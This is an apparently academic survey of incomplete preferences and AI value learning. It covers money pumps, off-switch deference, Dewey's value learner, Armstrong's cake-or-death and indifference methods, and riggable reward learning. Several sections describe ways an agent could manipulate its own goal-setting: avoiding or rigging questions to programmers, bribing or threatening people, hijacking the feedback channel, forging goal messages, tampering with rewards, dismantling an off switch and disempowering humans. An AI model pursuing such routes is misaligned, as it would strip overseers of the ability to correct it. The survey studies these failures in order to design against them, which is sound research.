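A is best if p is above 0.6, B is best if p is below 0.4, and C is best in between. If the buyer treats every weight from 0 to 1 as admissible, Levi's rule also permits all three cars. The buyer doesn't need a common scale for speed and safety to reach this result. Tripling the speed scores would move the boundaries to about 0.18 and 0.33, but each car would still be best for some value of p.

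The two rules treat poor compromises differently. Suppose the dealer replaces C with D, which scores 4 for speed and 4 for safety. Sen's rule permits D, because A is less safe than D and B is slower. Levi's rule excludes D, because D totals 4 whatever the weights, while at least one of A and B totals 5 or more.

A defender of Levi can point out that tossing a fair coin between A and B gives an expected score of 5 for each goal, which beats D on both. A defender of Sen can answer that the buyer will end up with only one of the cars, and may reasonably refuse to risk having no safety at all. Sen's rule also needs less information, because it uses only the order of the cars under each goal, whereas Levi's rule requires adding up scores.

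Levi's rule gives different advice depending on which weightings the buyer admits. If the buyer admits only weights between 0.45 and 0.55, it permits only C. If the buyer admits the two pure goals but no mixture of them, it permits A and B but not C. Narrowing the range makes the advice more definite, but the buyer then has to justify the narrower range, which again requires some way of comparing speed with safety.

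### How a dealer could exploit the buyer

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they make an agent a "money pump", someone whose money other people can take for nothing. Philosophers first raised this objection against circular preferences. In Gustafsson's opening example, a new professor with circular preferences among three contracts pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

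Now suppose the car buyer already owns A. A dealer offers to swap it for B. The buyer can't rank the two cars, so both rules permit the swap. The dealer then offers to swap back for a £100 fee. The buyer can't rank B against A with the fee either, and may accept again. After accepting both offers, the buyer has the original car and £100 less, although each trade was permissible.

The dealer can't rely on this, because the buyer might stop after the first trade and keep B. Gustafsson therefore constructs a sequence in which a buyer who thinks ahead has to lose. In terms of the cars, the buyer owns A and knows that the dealer will make the following offers in order, stopping as soon as the buyer accepts one:

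1. Keep A and pay £100.
2. Keep A and pay £200.
3. Swap A for B at no charge.
4. Swap A for B and pay £100.

A buyer who refuses all four offers keeps A and pays nothing, but working backward from offer 4 shows why a cautious buyer pays anyway. At offer 4, the buyer can't rank A against B with a £100 fee, and so might accept. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks getting B with a £100 fee, and can't lead to anything the buyer prefers to B without a fee, so a cautious buyer accepts offer 3. Refusing offer 2 then leads to B, which the buyer can't rank against A with a £200 fee, so the buyer might accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks a £200 fee, and can't lead to anything the buyer prefers to A with a £100 fee. The cautious buyer accepts offer 1 and pays £100 for a car that he or she already owned.

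Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences have no gaps. He assumes that a rational agent avoids an option with a possible disadvantage and no possible advantage, and that only the options still open matter at each stage. Several replies reject the second assumption.

### What it costs to avoid the loss

The buyer could take past choices into account. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility must end up worse off than they could have been. Thornley suggests that an agent with gaps never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. A buyer who has given up A for B will then refuse to pay a fee to get A back. The policy also works against the four offers. A buyer who has refused to pay £100 won't pay £200, and one who has refused B when it was free won't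 pay a fee for it. The buyer can therefore refuse offer 1, knowing that this will lead to A or B without any payment.

This policy requires memory, and it means that two buyers with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently. Someone who has always owned B is allowed to pay a fee to swap it for A, but someone who gave up A to get B is not. Gustafsson objects that neither buyer can now have A for free, so the lost chance to keep it is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the decision.

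A simpler policy is to trade only for something one prefers to what one has. This requires no memory, but it can make the buyer miss a gain. Suppose the dealer will swap A for B and then B for A plus £100. The buyer would refuse the first swap and never reach the second.

Another reply is "resolute choice", which means making a plan and keeping to it. The buyer could plan to refuse all four offers. Keeping such a plan may require someone with circular preferences to act against one of them, but this buyer doesn't have to, because none of the offers is better than keeping A. Gustafsson answers that the plan gives no good reason to refuse offer 4. The buyer decided against B with a fee because B without a fee was available, but it no longer is by offer 4. A resolute buyer therefore has to treat having made the plan as a reason in itself to follow it. Changing one's preferences to fit the plan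 would avoid this problem, but Gustafsson thinks it would concede that the original preferences were irrational.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that instrumental rationality should be judged by an agent's more basic desires rather than its preferences among outcomes. Losing £100 for nothing frustrates a desire for money, but an agent can prevent the loss by departing from its preferences at the crucial moment or by adjusting them temporarily. She concludes that only agents who want their choice dispositions to stay stable have an instrumental reason to follow the core rules of decision theory. The drawback is that other agents may rationally choose in ways that even they find hard to predict.

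The economist Michael Mandler replies by distinguishing two meanings of "preference". In *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001), he argues that rationality requires completeness or transitivity, but not both. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Suppose the buyer picks B over A on one occasion and A with a fee over B on another. If a preference is whatever a person chooses, the buyer's preferences are complete, because people always end up choosing something. But they aren't transitive, because the buyer would never pick A with a fee over A without one. If a preference is instead a judgment about which option is better, the buyer's preferences can be transitive but leave A and B unranked. Mandler argues in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) that choosing intransitively in this way need not be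 irrational.

Mandler's reply makes it harder to work out a person's goals from their behaviour. An observer who sees the buyer pick B can't tell whether the buyer thinks B is better, thinks the two are equally good, or can't rank them.

Gustafsson's four offers show that an agent with gaps in its ranking needs a way to coordinate its choices over time. A complete ranking is one way, but if past choices and plans are relevant, there are others.

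### Machines that can be torn between goals

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. His evidence is a set of impossibility theorems from population ethics. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, leads to a circle among populations such as these:

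- W is a small population of very happy people.
- X has the same people, slightly happier, and a huge number of others whose lives are barely worth living.
- Y has as many people as X, all equally well off, at a level just above that of the worst off in X.
- Z has as many people as Y, all slightly better off than in Y but still with very low welfare.

X seems no worse than W, because it only adds lives worth living and improves the existing ones. Y seems at least as good as X, because everyone in Y is equally well off. Z is better than Y, because everyone is better off. Yet W seems at least as good as Z, because the people in W have excellent lives. Together these judgments imply that Z is better than itself, so no utility function can be consistent with all four.

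Eckersley proposes leaving some of the comparisons open, and proves that the machine must leave at least two open. If it leaves only the comparison between W and Z open, the other three judgments imply that Z is better than W.

Alternatively, the machine could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one judgment is therefore violated with probability 1/4 or more. For a circle of n judgments, the bound is 1/n. Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking.

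An agent with an unresolved conflict between its goals still has to do something. Eckersley suggests that it could wait, ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, or do research to break the tie, but admits that none of these is ideal.

He also conjectures that powerful agents who are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other people, who might interfere. He conjectures that powerful agents who are uncertain of their objectives won't do so unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He has no proof of either conjecture, but points out that totalitarian politics has often relied on claims of moral certainty.

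The second conjecture is doubtful for an agent that averages over its possible goals and expects to learn nothing more, because its uncertainty then doesn't affect how it acts. Incomplete preferences may help more. Suppose leaving people in control scores 5 under each of two goals, while taking control scores 8 under one and 3 under the other. Sen's and Levi's rules then permit the agent to leave people in control, though they also permit it to take over. But if taking control scores 8 and 6, both rules require it. This can happen even when other people pose no threat, because they may own things that would help with both goals.

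### Forced choices and strict priorities

Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, usually without letting them say that they can't compare the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how forcing a choice can make a rational person look irrational.

In their model, a person has two utility functions. When forced to choose between options that conflict, the person adds the two up with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. To an AI that assumes a single utility function, the person seems to have a fixed mixture of the two and to make random errors. The size of the errors is

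σ = τ · |d₁ − d₂|

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two options under each goal, and τ measures how much the weight varies. For A and B, the differences are 10 and −10, so σ is 20τ. For A and C, they are 4 and −6, so σ is 10τ. For C and D, both are 2, so σ is zero. The person will always choose C over D but may waver between A and B, and the AI will mistake the wavering for errors.

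An AI that is sure of its own estimate has a reason to overrule the person. In the paper's version of the off-switch game, a model of when a robot should let a human stop it, such a robot never does best by deferring. The paper's main result is that if people can say that they can't compare two options, no other act beats deferring to a rational person. This is weaker than its result for a person with a single utility function, where deferring is always best if the robot is uncertain, because the robot may also have permissible acts other than deferring.

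Benavoli and colleagues propose a firmer rule for shutdown commands, using "lexicographic" utilities. The robot first compares acts by whether they obey the command, and considers its tasks only to break ties. With ordinary "Archimedean" utilities, enough small gains can outweigh any loss. If obeying a shutdown command is worth 100 points and each task is worth 10, a robot that could finish eleven more tasks by ignoring the command would gain 10 points overall. A larger bonus for obedience only raises the number of tasks needed. An infinite bonus would give every obedient act the same infinite total, so the robot would have no reason to do its tasks well.

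Unlike Sen's and Levi's rules, lexicographic utilities settle the conflict completely by giving one goal absolute priority. This can lead to absurd results. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with an absolute ban on killing might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk. Similarly, Gustafsson points out that someone who won't accept any chance of death for a second candy bar would pay a fixed amount to remove even the tiniest risk. A robot with lexicographic utilities might likewise give up a whole day's work to reduce its chance of missing a command by one in a billion. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case than killing, because the command is clear and people can prepare for what follows, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot.

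### Whether there is a true utility function to estimate

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) builds on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single utility function can fully represent human values. In assistance games, an AI tries to learn a person's utility function by interacting with them, but Spizzirri argues that this "true utility function" may not exist. The AI can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it assumes that they have one. More data wouldn't help it find the right weights for the person's values, because in Spizzirri's words "there is no right weighting to know".

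This depends on Berlin's view, which Spizzirri supports mainly by pointing to its influence. Two values that seem impossible to compare may still have an exchange rate that nobody has found. The small-improvement argument offers some independent support, but the graduate may simply be ignorant of the exchange rate too.

Designers could let an AI keep several objectives and discard only the options that are worse than another option on all of them. Spizzirri considers this an improvement but says it only postpones the problem, because the AI still has to pick one of the remaining options. It can use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale. Spizzirri thinks an AI that picks arbitrarily can no longer claim to follow human values.

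That seems too strong for a single choice. If a person's values permit both A and B, an AI that buys either car for them has respected those values. Arbitrary choices are more worrying when an AI makes millions of them. A content moderation system that always favoured free expression over safety when it couldn't rank them would in effect give free expression priority. Choosing at random would avoid this bias, but similar users would get different decisions.

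Even if Berlin is right, a value learner could try to estimate several utility functions for one person without deciding how much weight each should get. In one of Benavoli and colleagues' examples, a simulated chooser had two hidden utility functions and could keep both options when the functions ranked them differently. From 100 such choices, the learning method recovered two functions that would produce the same choices as the originals.

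## Learning the goal from evidence

A value learner treats its goal as a fact that it doesn't know yet. If something other than the agent's current opinion determines the goal, such as what its programmers meant, then the agent can learn the goal from evidence and has a reason to look for that evidence. But some early attempts to formalize this idea produced agents that avoid the evidence or arrange to get evidence that suits them.

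### Goals as hypotheses about what the programmers meant

Yudkowsky first argued that an AI could reason its way to an initial goal. Two years later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed that an AI should treat its top-level goals as hypotheses. An AI that is certain of its goals judges any change to them by those same goals, so it will usually stop its programmers from removing a goal.

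The AI has no such motive to protect a subgoal. Suppose it directs cars to the left side of the road only because it thinks this prevents accidents. Evidence that the right side is safer would give it a reason to switch. Yudkowsky wanted top-level goals to be equally open to correction, which requires the AI to see them as an approximation to something else, which he called "Friendliness". The programmers are the AI's main source of information about Friendliness.

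Yudkowsky's AI aims at the thing its description of Friendliness is supposed to describe. When a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the AI gives the plan an 81% chance of being friendly. An AI that aimed at whatever its concept of Friendliness happened to contain could succeed by replacing the contents with something easy to achieve. Aiming at a fixed description, such as fulfilling users' requests, would remove the reason to tamper with the concept, but the AI would then resist programmers who found a mistake in the description.

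What the programmers say is then ordinary evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI thinks an act is 90% likely to be friendly and imagines 100,000 possible worlds:

| | Programmer calls it friendly | Programmer calls it unfriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act is friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Act is unfriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

The AI's credence rises to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%, if the programmer calls the act friendly, and falls to 9 / 9,009, or 0.1%, if the programmer calls it unfriendly. If the programmer says nothing, the credence rises slightly, to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad acts than on good ones.

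The AI therefore has a reason to ask, like the car buyer who can find out which goal is right, and it doesn't need a separate goal of obeying or pleasing anyone. Yudkowsky thought such a goal would be dangerous. In one of his imaginary dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer objects, the AI concludes that its real goal is to make the programmer satisfied with its goals, and it plans to rewire the programmer's brain.

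Yudkowsky also gave a warning that later work bore out. A designer could give an AI several goals with numerical weights and have certain events adjust the weights. This might look like learning, but "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." The AI might pursue whichever events adjust the weights in a convenient direction.

His own design depends on the AI trusting its programmers. A young AI believes they are reliable largely because they have told it so. If it later finds a 0.2% chance that people overstate their confidence in everything, including their own reliability, nothing the programmers say can raise its confidence in their statements above 99.8%. If it catches them deliberately lying about something basic, it may have to doubt nearly everything they have taught it about its goal.

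### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, expressed the idea mathematically. He contrasted value learners with reinforcement learners, which try to maximize a reward signal. *Superintelligence 21*, a post from an online reading group, illustrates the difference with an owner who keeps describing an AI's acts as "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner would use it as evidence about what the owner wants.

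A wiki article credited to Dewey has the agent choose the act a with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u P(C(u) | w) · u(w)

Here e is the evidence the agent has seen so far, and w is a possible world, a full account of what happens, including what the agent will do later. P(w | e, a) is the probability of that world given the evidence and the act a. Each u is a candidate utility function, and u(w) is the score it gives w. C(u) is the claim that u is the correct utility function, so P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is correct if the agent is in world w. The agent scores each world under every candidate, weights the scores by how likely each candidate is to be correct in that world, and averages over the worlds. The 2011 paper used complete sequences of actions and observations instead of worlds.

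If an AI trusts its programmers completely, P(C(u) | w) for a function u that favours cake over death might be 1 in any world w where they have said that cake is better, and 0 in any world where they have said the opposite. The probabilities can be less extreme, and the agent may still be unsure of its goal after seeing all the evidence.

The post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that is delivering your sandwich and doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. It can find out by giving up a little utility. Suppose it gives equal weight to the goals of delivering to your home and delivering to your office. If it judges outcomes by this current mix of goals, delivering to either place is worth half a sandwich, and knowing where you are adds nothing. Dewey's formula instead scores each delivery by the goal that matches where you are. A correct delivery is then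 worth a whole sandwich, so the drone should give up the utility to find out.

The designer has to decide which worlds and utility functions to include in the formula, how to put the functions on one scale, and what "correct" means. The designer also has to supply P(C(u) | w), which determines what the agent will learn from any experience; the rest of the calculation is ordinary prediction.

As the same post points out, Dewey's learner is mathematically equivalent to an agent with one fixed utility function. The inner sum depends only on w, so a single function U(w) could replace it. The agent counts as a learner because U rewards different results after different evidence. If the designer chooses P(C(u) | w) badly, U may also reward the agent for getting convenient evidence.

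There is also a practical difficulty. An agent can't examine every possible future, so a real version might look only N steps ahead. Its later self would also look N steps ahead, and so would care about events that its present self ignores. The post compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that comes due just after that. In two years, the hedonist will worry about the repayment, which spoils part of the plan, so the hedonist has a reason to prevent that worry. An AI with a similar limit might modify itself so that its later self looks no further than the date where its present self stops.

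### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong's post *Cake, or death!* shows that a value learner can fail even in a simple case. An agent gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two utility functions. One awards a point for every cake the agent gives someone, and the other a point for every death it causes. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is right, and the answer will leave it certain.

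The naive design replaces P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given only the evidence so far and the act. The agent doesn't know what the programmer will say, so if it asks, this probability is 0.5 for both functions. The agent uses that same 0.5 in the world where the answer is "cake" and the world where it is "death". In effect, it judges what it will do after hearing the answer by the mixed goal it has now.

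By that mixed goal, one cake is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the agent asks, it has an even chance of making the cake or the deaths, so asking is worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, and behaves like an agent whose real goal is the mixture.

Restoring P(C(u) | w) solves this problem. In the world where the programmer says "cake", cake is correct with probability 1, so the cake is worth a full point. In the world where the programmer says "death", the three deaths are worth 3. Asking is now worth

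0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent then stays unsure and causes three deaths. So it asks.

Now suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will hear "cake", make one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 0.5 each, because the designer's rule changes them only when the agent hears an answer. It can then cause three deaths, worth 1.5 at those credences, so it avoids asking.

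| Design and situation | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Judges all outcomes by its present mixed goal | 1 | 1.5 |
| Judges each outcome by the goal correct in that world | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, but already knows that the answer is "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

The fault can also make an agent too eager to ask. Suppose it could make three cakes or cause one death, and knew that the programmer would say "cake". It would value asking at 3 points and not asking at 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 points to hear an answer it already knew.

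### Why no act should predictably change the agent's credences

In the last row of the table, asking would raise the agent's credence in cake from 0.5 to 1, and the agent knows this in advance. Armstrong's repair is to forbid such predictable shifts. For every act a and every candidate u,

E[P(C(u)) | a] = P(C(u))

The left side is the credence in u that the agent expects to have after doing a, averaged over everything it might then observe. The right side is its credence now. The post's name for this condition is "conservation of expected correctness". Credences can still change a lot, as long as the possible rises and falls balance on average. For example, an agent that is unsure what the programmer will answer might have a credence of 0.5 in cake. It expects the answer to move that credence to 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5, so the average is still 0.5.

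An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" can satisfy the condition only if its credence in cake is already 1. It then values three deaths at 0 and a cake at 1 whether or not it asks, so it no longer gains anything by avoiding the question.

Ordinary evidence satisfies the condition automatically. Suppose an agent will observe either o or its opposite, not-o, and let H be any hypothesis. If the agent updates properly, its credence in H after seeing o will equal its present credence in H on the supposition that o is true. Its expected future credence is therefore

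P(H | o) · P(o) + P(H | not-o) · P(not-o) = P(H and o) + P(H and not-o) = P(H)

In Yudkowsky's programmer example, the AI starts with 90,000 possible worlds in which the act is friendly. The programmer calls the act friendly in 72,000 of them, calls it unfriendly in 9, and says nothing in 17,991. Each response would change the AI's credence that the act is friendly, but together the responses only divide up the worlds the AI started with.

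A designer's rule for updating goals may not make this division. In the cake case, the agent knew that the programmer would say "cake", but the rule made the correct goal depend on whether the agent heard the word, rather than on what the programmer would say. The agent could therefore choose its goal by choosing whether to listen.

One commenter on the post doubted that the problem was real, because an agent that knows what the programmer would say should already know which world it is in. The reply was that an agent that doesn't ask is in a third world, where nobody gives an answer. The commenter then suggested defining a world by what would happen for each action the agent might take. "The programmer would say cake if asked" would then be true of a world even if nobody asked, and the problem would disappear. This ties the goal to a fact that the agent can discover but can't change.

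### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015) named the general problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Motivated value selection occurs when an agent's present values lead it to manipulate the process that will give it new ones. Designers can't prevent this by starting with an agent that has no values, because it would have no motive to do anything, including learn.

A capable agent would have many ways to get the answer it wanted. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask leading questions. People usually react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a trolley onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it, so the agent could ask about whichever version suited it and generalize from the reply. It could also bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself answers. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*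 (2019) describes a similar risk in agents that accept corrections. These agents have an incentive to talk people into removing obstacles to a higher score.

Armstrong also found a gap in his earlier repair. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the easier one to make, but it will find out before it acts. With a credence of 0.5 in each goal, it expects to make three of the easier thing, worth 1.5. If a reliable source is ready to tell it that the right goal is whichever is harder, the agent will avoid that source, because after hearing this it would make one of the harder thing, worth only 1.

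The original condition doesn't rule this out. Cake and death are equally likely to be the hard one, so the agent expects its credence in each goal to average 0.5 whether or not it listens. What listening changes is the link between a goal and a fact. If cake turns out to be easy, an agent that has listened will have a credence of 0 in cake, and one that hasn't will still have 0.5. Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold on the supposition of any fact h:

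E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

If an agent knows the source would tell it that the easy option is wrong, it must already believe that the option is wrong, so it gains nothing by not listening.

An agent that meets this condition and uses Dewey's formula has no reason to avoid information about its values that it can get without giving anything up. It values such information only because it leads to better decisions. Armstrong thought designers might want a young AI to have an added desire to learn its values, but such an AI might avoid people who would make it doubt what it had learned. He also said he didn't know how to build an agent that met the stronger condition, or whether the condition was too strict to be useful.

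*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies a related condition to an agent that learns its utility function from rewards. The agent may take only actions that don't bias this evidence. It can try to bring about good states of the world but can't raise its score by tampering with the rewards. It still learns, because an individual reward can change its credences even though no permitted action changes what those credences will be on average.

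### Paying an agent to accept a new goal

In Armstrong's other method, the agent has one goal at a time, and its designers compensate it exactly for any change to that goal. The method doesn't involve probabilities of correctness. His 2014 post *Proper value learning through indifference* explains it with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam could offer to give £9 a day to the malaria charity in return. The donor would value the £10 given to Oxfam as much as £1 given to the malaria charity, and so would neither gain nor lose by agreeing.

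An AI's designers can pay it in utility instead of money. Suppose the agent follows u and a signal tells it to switch to v. Its overall utility then changes from u to

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

E(v | u→v) is the amount of v the agent expects to achieve if the switch happens, and E(u | u→u) is the amount of u it would have expected to achieve if the switch had failed. To give the second figure a clear meaning, Armstrong sends the signal through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

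Suppose the agent expects 10 units of u if it keeps its goal and 4 units of v if it switches. After switching, its expected total is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, the same as before, so it has no reason to block the signal or to provoke it. If it could arrange to get 50 units of v after the switch, the total would still be 50 − 50 + 10 = 10, so it has no reason to prepare for its new goal either. It pursues u as though its goal would never change until the signal arrives, and then it pursues v.

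This indifference can have bad results. An agent that bakes cakes now and will soon switch to growing vegetables would pave over the garden if that let it bake one more cake. Armstrong accepts that the method requires such behaviour, though it may be undesirable. An indifferent agent might also neglect the equipment through which people change its goals, or create other agents without that equipment. Similarly, an agent that doesn't care whether anyone switches it off won't defend itself against the off switch, but it may dismantle the switch if it needs the parts.

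A commenter on the 2014 post objected that this isn't value learning at all, because the AI merely doesn't resist while people force new values on it. The commenter also worried that it wouldn't resist a saboteur. Armstrong answered that the AI accepts changes only through channels that its designers have specified, such as certain conversations with certain people, and resists all others. The difficulty then lies in specifying the channels. If the designers choose a foolish rule for when to change the AI's goal, the AI will follow it without objection.

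An indifferent agent accepts correction because it loses nothing by doing so, while an uncertain agent accepts it because the correction may be informative. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference and uncertainty as separate approaches. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models an uncertain robot, which knows that its estimate of utility may be wrong.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

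*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, which serves here as a utility function and assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. In the main example, a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and takes that parent's answer as the right goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker goal and 1 under the doctor goal.

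Whether this counts as learning depends on what the parents would say. If they are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, then asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled in advance. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning "uninfluenceable". Formally, there must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that after any history h

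P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent learns from its experience which environment it is in. The environment determines the goal, which the agent's actions cannot change.

Now suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Both answers are then equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. The learning process is therefore "unriggable", meaning that the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. But the child can still influence the result. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking after asking the mother and certain of medicine after asking the father, so no fixed rule could assign a correct goal to that environment.

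If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that ordinary evidence has no predictable direction. The converse is false, since the process with independent parents is unriggable but can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, however. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same expected rewards, and so the same best behaviour, if one may use a large enough set of environments and invent new reward functions. For the independent parents, the right goal becomes 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both would say "banker", and half of each reward when they would disagree. After the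 mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and the goals average out to exactly the banker reward. Neither parent recommended anything like these goals, though.

An unriggable learning process can still allow some kinds of manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal without changing which side it will play. The chance that its goal is a win for white is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would forbid this, because if the coin lands heads, the reversal completely changes the goal.

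A riggable learner can behave even more strangely. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now incurs a penalty of 1 whatever the right career is. The rewards are then:

| | Banker reward | Doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by one point under both goals. But the child will be scored by the banker reward after asking the mother, which gives 9, and by the doctor reward after asking the father, which gives 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent do it.

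They then trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares, with money to the north worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope to the south worth 1 to a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per move. They compared the standard agent with one that treated the answer the mother would give as correct, even if it never asked her. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the standard agent walked to her and back before collecting the money, and scored 9.5. The other agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided them and took the money. This scored 4.9 by its own goal, which gave the two careers equal weight, but −0.1 by the correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to score 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the correct goal, because the father was often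 wrong.

These experiments show the consequences of a learning rule in a tiny world where the researchers decided which parent was right, but not how often a large AI system would find such opportunities.

The second agent used a fix that works for any learning process. The fix ties the goal to what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some standard way. Suppose people tell an AI to pursue the goal written in an envelope. The AI can't affect a goal they wrote an hour ago, but if they will write it an hour from now, the AI can write the message itself. If the AI's goal is instead whatever they would have written had they never switched it on, forging a message is pointless, because a forgery contains no information about what they would have written.

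People often want to correct an AI while it is running, after seeing what it does, but Armstrong and colleagues say that any process that lets them do so will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process instead requires the designers to settle much more in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. The AI also has to estimate an answer that nobody will ever give. A commenter on the 2014 indifference post made a similar point about young AIs. It is easy to tell one to follow whatever the programmers type into a certain field, but the AI can affect that field. Nobody yet knew how to define the programmers' real intentions so that the AI couldn't affect them.

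### Refining values without an outside authority

In the cake or death problem, the agent can ask a programmer who knows the answer. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, consider agents that have nobody to ask and improve their values by thinking about their options in more detail. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first, they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that gives both of them what they want.

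The mathematics resembles Armstrong's repair. London and Mohseni require an agent's present valuation of an act to equal the valuation it expects to have after thinking more carefully. Suppose an act A turns out to have two versions, worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability that doing A would mean doing the version worth u₁. The requirement is

U(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂]

Someone who expects to like every job less after a closer look should already value them less. This rules out thinking, or refusing to think, in order to raise or lower one's valuation of an act.

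The agent can still expect to gain by refining its values. Suppose the arborist values a share of the orange at 5, because it is equally likely to be the seeds, worth 9, or the rind, worth 1. Recognising the difference doesn't change the average, but it lets the arborist ask for the seeds and get 9. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. Their result is a counterpart to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility.

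Their result applies when people make their existing commitments more precise, as when Kate decides that "useful work" means surgery at the local hospital. It doesn't cover experiences that replace a person's preferences with new ones. It also assumes that the agent has accurate expectations about its own reflection. An arborist who wrongly expected the discussion to be pointless might start fighting over the orange before learning that the baker had no use for the seeds.

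## Whether evidence can single out one goal

A value learner needs three things before it can learn from evidence: a set of candidate goals, a prior, which is its starting credence in each goal, and a likelihood, which is the probability it gives to an observation if a certain goal is the right one. Suppose an AI assistant wants to find out whether a car buyer cares about speed or safety, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. It assumes that people who care about speed choose the sports car A over the slow, safe car B 80% of the time, and that people who care about safety do so 20% of the time. If the buyer chooses A, the assistant's credence in speed rises to

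0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

But suppose the assistant thinks the buyer has mixed up the two brochures and mistaken A for the safe car. It should then swap the two percentages, and the same purchase will lower its credence in speed to 0.2.

More evidence can correct a bad prior, but it makes a bad likelihood more harmful. If the buyer picks A in ten similar choices, an assistant with the first likelihood will put the odds at about a million to one in favour of speed, while an assistant with the second will put the same odds on safety.

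### Why observation doesn't supply the likelihood

In a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls the likelihood "arbitrary and not a fact about the world", and concludes that designers cannot be sure of getting it right. This is one of Shah's two main reasons for doubting that uncertainty about utility would make a superintelligent AI safe. The other is that the right utility function may not be among the candidates.

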